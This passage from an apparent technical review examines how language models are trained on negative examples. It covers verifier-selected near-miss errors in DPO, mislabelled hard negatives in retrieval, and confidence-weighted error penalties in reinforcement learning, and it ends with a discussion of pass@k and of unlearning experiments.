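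The results also seem to conflict with the experiments on sampled hallucinations, in which a model's own descriptions of images worked better than those of stronger models. One possible reason is that the maths models had already been through reinforcement learning, which penalizes a model's own errors. More training against the same kind of error may therefore have helped little.

### Selecting near misses with a verifier

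A cheaper approach is to search existing solutions for near misses. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, did this for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their verifier, a collection of small language models and algebra software, compares a solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of error from 0 upwards. A weighted sum gives the overall wrongness:

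$$0.25\,s_{\text{answer}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{logic}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{symbols}} + s_{\text{meaning}} + s_{\text{structure}}) + 0.10\,s_{\text{order}}$$

In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gets $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. The verifier gives the answer an error score of 1.0 and the logic a score of 0.41 because the last two steps contradict each other. The other scores are close to zero, and the overall wrongness score is 0.37.

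Lu and colleagues began with about 600,000 solutions and removed those that were empty, flawless or hopeless. From the rest they built roughly 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in logic or structure. For comparison, they drew random pairs from the same pool and used only the final answer to decide which solution was better. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K.

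| Starting model | Test | No DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned on maths solutions | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than those trained on the random pairs in every comparison. They also scored 1.5 to 3.8 points higher than the starting models, a much larger gain than PNS brought to reinforcement learning. The DPO scores are averages over several training runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

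It is less clear that the near misses caused the improvement. The verifier also chose the better solution in each pair, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers can matter more than that of rejected ones. A MATH solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, or go wrong only in its last calculation, so the final answer can be a noisy label. Lu and colleagues suspect that this noise is why the random pairs lowered the MATH scores. If so, part of the benefit comes from cleaner labels.

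The trained model may not be likely to make these errors either. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a 7-billion-parameter model generated the pool, and that some of the solutions may be unlike those a model a fifth of the size would produce. They say they select errors that a model makes with high confidence, but their training weights favour solutions with low confidence and high perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns low probability. The weights vary only between 0.5 and 2, so this probably had a limited effect.

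### Distractors refreshed from the current model

A fixed set of errors also becomes outdated as the model improves. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this in *PolicyLong*, in the different setting of training models to use very long texts. They find the places in a document where the current model is most uncertain about the next word. Then they search a large collection for passages that reduce this uncertainty, and search again for passages that merely resemble the helpful ones. They shuffle all these passages, put them in front of the document and train the model to predict the text as usual.

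The look-alike passages are distractors in the model's input. Training doesn't directly lower the probability of any wrong answer, so PolicyLong is related to the methods above but isn't one of them. It is useful here because Jia and colleagues repeated the whole search with the current model at each of four stages, and also tested a version that chose the distractors once, with the original model. The table shows average scores on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, at lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Because the threshold rises, later stages use only places where the model is more uncertain.

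| Distractors | Search repeated with current model | Rising threshold | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 66.66 |
| No | Yes | No | 67.14 |
| Yes | No | No | 67.46 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 67.56 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 67.91 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.53 |

Adding fixed distractors raised the score by 0.80. Repeating the search then added 0.10 without the rising threshold and 0.62 with it. The repeated search also replaces the helpful passages, so these small gains can't be credited to the new distractors alone. Fresh, model-specific distractors may be better than fixed ones, but adding any distractors made a bigger difference.

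Jia and colleagues do not check that the look-alike passages are unhelpful. This hardly matters in their setting, because a useful passage among the distractors only gives the model more information to work with. But when training lowers the probability of answers labelled "wrong", mislabelling a correct answer makes the model less likely to give it.

### When the supposed error is correct

Any search for convincing errors will also turn up correct answers, because they most resemble other correct answers, and the check will mislabel some of them as errors. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and makes no other mistakes. A developer applies it to 1,000 candidates that look obviously wrong, of which 10 are correct, and to 1,000 plausible ones, of which 400 are correct. For simplicity, assume the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to each obviously wrong-looking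 candidate and 0.10 to each plausible one.

| | Obvious candidates | Plausible candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10 | 400 |
| Correct answers marked wrong (5%) | 0.5 | 20 |
| Their share of all negatives | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| Total push against wrong answers | 0.99 | 60 |
| Total push against correct answers | 0.0005 | 2.0 |

The last two rows use the unlikelihood penalty, which pushes on each answer in proportion to its probability. Switching to plausible candidates makes the useful push about 60 times larger and the harmful push 4,000 times larger, even though the checker is no worse than before.

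The problem also grows as a model improves, because there are fewer real errors to find. When the share of correct samples rises from 40% to 80%, the share of this checker's negatives that are mislabelled rises from 3.2% to 17%.

The best data on how common this is comes from retrieval systems, which search a collection for passages that answer a query. For hard negatives, their developers usually use high-ranking passages that no annotator has marked as relevant. But annotators read only a few passages per query, so many relevant ones have no label. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, had GPT-4o-mini look for relevant passages among the hard negatives of six datasets and had GPT-4o confirm what it found.

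In MS MARCO, the largest dataset, 326,301 of 485,823 training queries had at least one mislabelled negative. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. The share was 33% in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 3% in the cleanest dataset. Each query has many negatives, and most of the affected queries had only one or two mislabelled ones, so the share of negatives that were mislabelled is much lower.

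Thakur and colleagues then compared ways of handling these passages. The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over seven datasets not used in training. The score is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of mislabelled negatives | E5 (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Delete every affected query | 42.3 | – |
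| Delete only the mislabelled passages | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as correct | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Avoid all negatives that score close to the labelled answer | 43.1 | – |

Relabelling worked best for both models. Most of the benefit seems to come from the correct examples it adds, rather than from removing the wrong labels. Deleting the mislabelled passages also removes the wrong labels, but it helped E5 only slightly and made Qwen2.5-7B worse.

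The relabelling is unreliable. On 670 passages, GPT-4o agreed with human assessors at a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the question of whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. To allow for such doubtful cases, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, relabel a passage only if a language model ranks it above the original answer, and discard passages that rank lower but still contain part of an answer. Doing both worked better than either alone.

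A program can check the final answers to maths problems, so mislabelled negatives should be rarer there. In one ablation, Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the generated solutions be wrong, then ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B without prior reinforcement learning. The model's average score on the five maths tests was 33.28 before training. It rose to 34.53 with the full method but fell to 26.99 without the requirement.

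Di and colleagues explain the drop by saying that when both solutions in a pair are correct, the model has no contrast to learn from. But a lack of contrast alone should have left the score near 33. A fall of more than six points suggests that training suppressed sound reasoning. The same ablations provide some of the better evidence for using convincing errors. Without the reward model's score, the generated errors were still wrong but less convincing, and the average fell to 32.32, below that of the untrained model.

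Checking final answers does not entirely prevent correct solutions from being used as negatives, because the reference answers are sometimes wrong. When the reference is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and its sound reasoning can earn it close to the maximum PNS reward of 2. Such cases may be rare, but the reward favours these solutions even though they should not become negatives.

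### Why generated negatives can backfire

In retrieval, writing negatives from scratch has often made results worse, even though it should avoid mislabelling because the writer can put in a mistake on purpose. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small retrieval model with different negatives and tested it on four datasets. Mined negatives are the high-ranking passages described above.

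| Negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random passages | 62.81 |
| Mined | 64.65 |
| Generated with a simple prompt | 1.71 |
| Generated by breaking one requirement | 11.45 |
| Mined, plus some generated with a simple prompt | 63.05 |
| CausalNeg (their full method) | 66.55 |

Training on generated negatives alone made the model nearly useless, and adding just three of them to fifteen mined ones lowered the average score. Zhang and colleagues found two causes. Many generated passages were too vague or off topic to be good near misses. About 24% of the generated passages also formed their own clusters when the researchers grouped all passages by similarity, which mined passages never did.

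The other cause is that even good generated passages have a recognizable style. A model can lower its loss by learning that text in this style is always wrong, without assessing its relevance. The training records fit this explanation. At the start, a generated negative had 1.3 times as much weight in the loss as a mined one, but by the end it had less than a hundredth as much, because the model had learned to reject generated passages as a group.

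CausalNeg addresses both causes. A language model first lists the requirements that a correct passage meets, then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them, for instance by describing events of 2017 when the query concerns 2019. This is close to Winston's near miss. The prompt includes real passages as examples of style, and an extra term in the loss keeps the generated negatives from clustering at one level of similarity to the query. On TriviaQA, the full method scored 59.02, compared with 56.75 for mined negatives alone. Removing the extra term lowered the full method's score to 57.61, and keeping the term but generating the negatives with a simple prompt lowered it to 57.11, so both parts contribute.

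The same shortcut is available in PNS. In every pair, the target model wrote the chosen solution and the generator wrote the rejected one, so a model could tell them apart by style alone. This is a realistic concern because Ren and Sutherland found that all ChatGPT-written responses count as similar in training, whatever their topic. The mistakes in the generated solutions must matter to some extent, or removing the reward model's score would have made no difference. To find out how much, researchers could have the generator write the chosen, correct solutions too, so that style no longer shows which solution is wrong.

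## Should reinforcement learning punish confident errors harder?

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of a recognizable style, because the same model writes both the correct and the wrong answers. But GRPO gives all the wrong answers in a group the same penalty, whether the model is nearly certain of them or rarely produces them. Several groups have tried increasing the penalty with the model's confidence, and most report better results than plain GRPO. Much of the improvement may come from penalizing all wrong answers more heavily, which is simpler and has stronger evidence behind it.

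### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, then trained one version of the model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in maths, and sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. To measure pass@k, they sampled 256 answers to each test problem.

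| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on its mistakes came within a point of GRPO's pass@1 on MATH, although it was never rewarded for a correct answer. It also kept the untrained model's pass@256, while training on correct answers lowered it by almost six points. The AIME differences are less reliable because the test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

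Training on wrong answers seems to bring out skills the model already has. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer more directly. Training on wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 in the direct mode. Before this training, the model already scored 94.5 in thinking mode.

Weighted-REINFORCE, the last row of the table, is their compromise. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm for this kind of training, and the weighted version multiplies the reward for correct answers by $\lambda = 0.1$:

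$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The small reward also makes training more stable. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE.

### Why the two halves differ at all

It is odd that the two halves produce such different models. By Zhu and colleagues' definitions, the first loss is minus the total probability of the correct answers, and the second is the total probability of the wrong ones. These totals sum to one, so

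$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi(y) = 1 - \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y) = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}$$

The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. With unlimited samples, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones would change the model in the same way, and $\lambda$ would affect only the size of the steps. The differences in the table must therefore come from the small number of samples and practical details, such as making several updates from one batch.

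When the model always solves a problem, the true gradient is zero, but training on correct answers still raises the probability of the eight solutions it happened to sample and lowers the probability of equally good solutions it did not sample. Over many rounds, this can narrow the model to a few solutions. Training on wrong answers has no effect on such a problem, because there are none. When the model never solves a problem, training on correct answers has no effect, while training on wrong answers moves probability from the eight sampled failures to other failures or to nonsense. GRPO skips both kinds of problem because all the advantages are zero.

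If this is right, training on wrong answers alone should work best when the model can already solve most of the problems, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B could on MATH. Most later evidence supports this. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), whose experiments included Llama-3.1-8B, found that the method worked well on tasks that suited the model but brought minimal gains on others. *R³L* (2026) argues that when most samples fail, training strongly suppresses likely errors but makes the alternatives only slightly more likely, so the model gradually loses its structured behaviour.

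Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models. They compared the results with those of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, but its pass@32 only matched DAPO's. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse, which fits the explanation less well because this model was the strongest of the three at maths.

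### A penalty for errors that training has made likelier

Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method barely penalizes tokens the model is nearly certain of. Xu and colleagues have nearly the opposite concern. They argue that GRPO's uniform penalty lets overconfident errors crowd out other lines of reasoning. Their method, ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty), multiplies the advantage of each wrong answer:

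$$A_i^{\text{ACE}} = A_i\,\big(1 + \alpha \log(1 + e^{c_i})\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the increase in the answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\alpha$, usually 1, sets the strength of the extra penalty. Correct answers keep their ordinary advantage. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. Overconfident errors have become more likely ($c > 0$), exploratory errors are about as likely as before ($c \approx 0$), and self-correcting errors have become less likely ($c < 0$). With $\alpha = 1$, the multiplier is 3.13 for $c = 2$, 1.69 for $c = 0$ and 1.05 for $c = -3$.

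In the Australian example, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If the probability of Sydney has stayed at 0.60 since the start of training, ACE changes its advantage to −0.98. If a rare wrong answer in the same group has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, its advantage becomes −1.96, so each appearance of the rare error is penalised twice as much as the common one. This could backfire, because lowering the probability of a rare answer tends to raise that of the model's most likely answer.

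ACE also keeps a weakness that Zhu and colleagues consider a strength. It multiplies the penalty, but the push on a sampled token's logit still shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose the probability of a one-token error rises from 0.60 to 0.99. ACE's multiplier grows from 1.69 to 1.97, but $1 - p$ falls from 0.40 to 0.01, so the push drops from 0.68 to 0.02 times the ordinary advantage. At 0.99, ACE's push is almost twice GRPO's but still tiny.

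Xu and colleagues show that ACE's extra gradient approximates a penalty on wrong answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference model, whereas an ordinary penalty for departing from the reference model also holds back correct answers. They also prove that ACE can improve the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates, but only under the assumption that updates from overconfident errors point in a more useful direction than the rest.

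They tested ACE on top of both GRPO and DAPO. The table shows pass@32 on MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

ACE raised pass@32 in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.0 points, and pass@1 by 0.4 to 1.2. These are averages over five training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for pass@32 are less than a point either way, so the gains over GRPO are probably not due to chance.

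The Llama results do not support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that ACE expands what a model can solve. GRPO lowered Llama's pass@32 by 5.5 points, and ACE recovered only 2.2 of them. With eight or more tries, the untrained model did better than either version trained with ACE. On AIME 2025, Llama's pass@32 was 10.8 before training, 7.0 after GRPO and 8.2 with ACE.

### Confidence, or simply a larger penalty?

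The formula above uses the total change in an answer's log-probability, but Xu and colleagues' published algorithm divides this change by the number of tokens, as do their experimental settings and sample code. Dividing by length nearly removes the differences between errors.

| Change in log-probability of a 500-token answer | Multiplier from the total | Multiplier after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
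| +2 | 3.13 | 1.695 |
| 0 | 1.69 | 1.693 |
| −3 | 1.05 | 1.690 |

No realistic amount of training would restore the difference for overconfident errors. Suppose the reference model gave the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.8. Even if training made every token certain, the multiplier would rise only to 1.81. ACE with division by length is therefore close to GRPO with all penalties multiplied by 1.69.

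That change alone might explain the improvement. Tang and colleagues varied the weights of correct and wrong answers separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that training depended mainly on the ratio between them. The best ratio they tried gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. Multiplying the weight of every wrong answer by 1.69 gives correct answers 0.59 times the weight of wrong ones.

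The same calculation works for the other values of $\alpha$ that Xu and colleagues tested on this model.

| $\alpha$ | Multiplier at $c = 0$ | Weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones | Pass@32 on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 91.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 0.42 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 0.22 | 92.0 |

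The best result falls close to the ratio that Tang and colleagues recommend. A simple control that multiplies every penalty by 1.69, regardless of confidence, would settle the question, but Xu and colleagues do not report one in the main experiments or the appendices.

In the ACE experiments, a smaller share of errors were overconfident with ACE than with GRPO, and the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell more slowly. But Tang and colleagues found that penalizing all wrong answers more heavily also keeps entropy higher, and this could reduce overconfident errors too.

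One ablation provides some evidence that confidence matters. Xu and colleagues replaced $\log(1 + e^{c})$ with ReLU, which equals $c$ when $c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This version adds nothing to the penalty for exploratory or self-correcting errors. Its pass@32 was 93.1, between GRPO's 91.3 and standard ACE's 94.3.

The interpretation again depends on whether the main experiments divided by length. If they did, the ReLU multiplier for the first answer in the 500-token table would be 1.004, so training would hardly differ from GRPO and the gain of 1.8 points would be hard to explain. But according to one sentence in the appendix, the main experiments used the total. In that case, targeting overconfident errors may well have produced the 1.8 points. The other 1.2 points would then come from the extra penalty in standard ACE, which is largest for errors whose probability has not changed,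 the exploratory errors that ACE is supposed to leave mostly alone.

### Rewards weighted by current confidence

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, use the model's current probability, not its change since the start of training. Their confidence score $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens:

$$s = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A correct answer earns $+s$ and a wrong one $-s$. The reasoning comes from human learning. A hesitant correct answer may be a lucky guess, while a confident wrong answer suggests a serious misunderstanding.

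Simply penalizing each wrong answer by its confidence fails in GRPO, because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Their rewards are −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.4, with a mean of −0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, so training makes the least confident answer more likely, although it is wrong. Ordinary GRPO would give all four answers the same reward, so their advantages would be zero.

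Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they added the rewards to GSPO, a relative of GRPO. After a few steps the model gave only wrong answers, and the probability of its answers had fallen by several orders of magnitude. Giving wrong answers with low confidence was an easy way to reduce the penalty.

To address this, ConfClip clips the rewards to between 0.8 and 1 for correct answers and between −1 and −0.8 for wrong ones. In a group of up to nine answers with at least one correct, every wrong answer then gets a negative advantage. But clipping does not help when all the answers are wrong. The four rewards above become −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. Dividing by the now smaller standard deviation gives advantages of −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58, so training still makes three of the wrong answers more likely.

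ConfClip scored higher than GRPO in most tests. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.3% on MATH and from 78.4% to 79.2% on GSM8K. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 71.5% to 72.4% on MATH and from 82.3% to 85.2% on GSM8K, but fell from 50.3% to 50.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The method also gives confident correct answers a larger reward, so these results do not isolate the effect of penalizing confident errors. Under GSPO, the model's final confidence was about the same with or without ConfClip. Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for correct and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the method makes errors less confident.

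*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes a steeper penalty, intended for groups without a correct answer. A wrong answer of $T$ tokens gets the reward

$$-\frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{s}{\gamma - s}$$

where $s$ is the same confidence score and developers tune the constant $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, an error with $s = 0.9$ gets nine times the penalty of an equally long one with $s = 0.5$. The formula also penalizes long errors less than short ones.

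### Later rivals

More recent methods choose more carefully which errors, or which parts of them, to penalize. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that passes a few public tests may still contain a mistake. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, 20.7% of Qwen3-4B's passing solutions were wrong.

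Their method, NOPO, therefore trains only on failures. Like ACE, it scales the penalty according to $c$, the change since the reference model, but its factor is $2\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1.76 for $c = 2$, 1.00 for $c = 0$ and 0.09 for $c = -3$. NOPO nearly stops penalizing errors that training has already made much less likely, whereas ACE never goes below GRPO's ordinary penalty. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group's answers that passed the check, so a problem on which every attempt failed has no effect.

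Across five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 to 52.9, compared with 50.7 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.9 for GRPO. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 52.1, 48.8 and 48.3. Removing the group weight made the results worse, which is consistent with the idea that lowering the probability of errors is harmful on problems the model cannot solve. The ablation did not test the group weight with a uniform penalty, so the benefit of using confidence is again unclear.

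Tang and colleagues varied the penalty on individual tokens in wrong answers. The model's entropy rose when they increased the penalty on the most probable fifth of those tokens, and fell when they increased it on the least probable fifth. This matches the earlier calculations for steps against Sydney and Melbourne. It is the most direct support in this group for penalizing likely errors more, at least if the aim is to keep a variety of answers available.

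They used the finding in a method, A3PO, which strengthens the penalty on high-probability tokens in wrong answers and the reward for low-probability tokens in correct ones. They gradually removed the extra weight during training, because training collapsed when they kept it too long. A3PO's average over five benchmarks was 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE's on each of three models. As with ConfClip, changes to the rewards for correct answers may explain part of the gain.

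*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid penalizing the sound steps in a wrong solution, much as Mask-DPO avoids penalizing the true sentences in a rejected answer. The method compares the model's internal representation of each token in a wrong answer with its representations of tokens in correct answers to the same problem, and reduces the penalty for tokens that match more closely.

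| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks. Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO on two of the three models, which suggests its advantage is real but doesn't hold for every model. ResRL did better still without using confidence, so knowing which steps are wrong may be at least as useful as knowing how confident the model is.

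NOPO, A3PO and ResRL have been tried mainly on Qwen models or their derivatives. The main evidence from another family is still the Llama results for ACE and those in *Mirage or Method?*, and neither set is encouraging.

### What pass@k shows

Most of these studies measure success by pass@k, and the strongest claims are about large $k$. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

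| Probability of the correct answer | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 27.5% | 92.4% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A high pass@256 therefore shows that the correct answer has kept a probability of roughly 1% or more on most problems. A fall in pass@256 means that training has made some correct answers very unlikely. But pass@256 is almost the same for a model that is right one time in ten as for one that is right nine times in ten.

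Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. When Xu, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with Weighted-REINFORCE, pass@512 rose from 51.1 to 63.6, but pass@1 fell from 25.0 to 22.4. GRPO did the reverse, raising pass@1 to 37.2 and lowering pass@512 to 48.5. The Weighted-REINFORCE model is better for a developer who can test hundreds of programs and keep one that works, while the GRPO model is better for a user who asks once and trusts the answer.

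Some successes at large $k$ may also be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. A model that spreads its wrong answers more widely will sometimes hit the right number without a valid argument. Luck is less of a concern for programming problems, where a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

Pass@k also doesn't depend on how a model distributes probability among its incorrect responses. Suppose three models are asked for the capital of Australia, and each answers Canberra with probability 0.25. The first puts the remaining 0.75 on Sydney, the second divides it equally among Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and the third puts it on "I don't know". All three have the same pass@k for every $k$, even though the first keeps repeating one false answer and the third never gives one.

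A better pass@k is no evidence of better calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that accuracy improved while calibration got worse. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became excessively confident even in its wrong answers.

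## Do suppressed errors come back as other errors?

When training makes one wrong answer rarer, the model gives other answers more often, and these may be wrong too. In several experiments, suppressed content returned in different words, or its probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. But these experiments mostly concern forgotten facts, refusals and maths solutions. Nobody seems to have followed a model's factual errors through training to see which answers replaced them.

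### The elimination argument

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, gives the optimistic view. Cheng argues that what makes an answer good depends on the user, the context and many competing qualities, so no finite set of examples can specify it. Errors, in contrast, are separate items that a developer can check without knowing the ideal answer. For example, the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is wrong in any context. In principle, a developer could list the errors and suppress them one by one. Each suppression would shrink the space of possible answers, and no later one would reopen it. Eventually nearly every remaining answer would be acceptable, so the probability would have to end up on good answers.

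Cheng uses this to explain why Zhu and colleagues' model improved after training on wrong answers alone. The claim covers safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, but Cheng accepts that qualities such as tone and creativity may need positive examples.

A list of negative examples cannot cover every error. The rule "do not contradict established facts" covers an unlimited number of false statements, but a negative example suppresses only one of them. A single false claim can also be worded in many ways. In an earlier example, ten phrasings of "Sydney" had a probability of 0.06 each, or 0.60 in total. If training removes one phrasing and the remaining answers keep their proportions, the total for Sydney falls only to 0.57. After nine phrasings are removed, it is still 0.13.

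It is also doubtful that suppressed errors stay suppressed. Training changes a model's weights rather than adding to a list of forbidden answers, so a later step can undo an earlier one. If training has lowered the probability of "Sydney" from 0.60 to 0.40 and it is still the most likely answer, a step against a rarer error raises it again.

### Removing one error completely

Even if training could remove an error completely and leave the proportions of the other answers unchanged, the result would depend on what those answers are. The table compares the model from the Australian example with a weaker one that assigns probabilities of 0.60 to Sydney, 0.25 to Melbourne, 0.10 to Perth and 0.05 to Canberra.

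| Answers removed | Familiar model: Canberra | Familiar model: error mass | Less knowledgeable model: Canberra | Less knowledgeable model: error mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Sydney | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Sydney and Melbourne | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Removing Sydney works very well for the familiar model and does little for the other. In general, if the error mass is $E$ and training removes an error with probability $p$, the new error mass is

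$$E' = \frac{E - p}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - E' = \frac{p\,(1 - E)}{1 - p}$$

The improvement is proportional to $1 - E$, the probability the model already gives to answers that aren't wrong. This fits the earlier finding that training on wrong answers alone works best on problems the model can mostly solve. $E'$ is also the share of the removed probability that goes to other errors, 25% for the familiar model and 87.5% for the less knowledgeable one.

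Birthdays are the extreme case. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. A developer could list all the wrong dates here, but after removing 300 of them, the model would still be right only one time in 65. Removing the rest would eventually leave only the right date, but giving the model that date at the start would be much quicker.

Real training steps don't preserve proportions either. As derived earlier, a small step against the leading error favours the next most likely answer. In the less knowledgeable model, Melbourne would get 74% of what Sydney loses. Canberra would get only 8%, compared with 12.5% under proportional sharing.

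### The same fact in other words

The closest measurements come from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular content, such as private information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning mainly on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The developer teaches the model the answers, then tries to remove some of them.

Gradient ascent, which only lowers the log-likelihood of the unwanted answer, broke the model, which replied "always always always" even when asked which city the Acropolis is in. This counted as perfect forgetting under standard metrics because the old answers had a probability of zero.

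Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler method that pushes less hard against an unwanted answer as its probability falls below the original level. Li and colleagues asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model what language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Before unlearning, its answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, its answer was "She mainly writes in English." The probability score of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the new answer was only 0.20, but the model had kept the main claim, that she writes in English. Cheng cites NPO as a success of training on negatives alone.

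An 8-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. When asked for a book like *The Town That Drowned*, it still named *The Village That Vanished*. Other answers changed more. The model originally described one book as covering diet and health in developed and developing countries, but after unlearning it described the book as focusing on Africa. This looks more like a new claim than a paraphrase, and someone trying to correct errors might have introduced a new one.

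To test whether such cases were typical, Li and colleagues collected varied answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A judge model rated how similar each group was in meaning to the answers that training was supposed to remove. The most likely group was the most similar. Answers from the NPO-trained model scored only slightly lower than this group and higher than the middle one. They were also much closer to the answers training was supposed to remove than were answers from a model that had never seen the facts.

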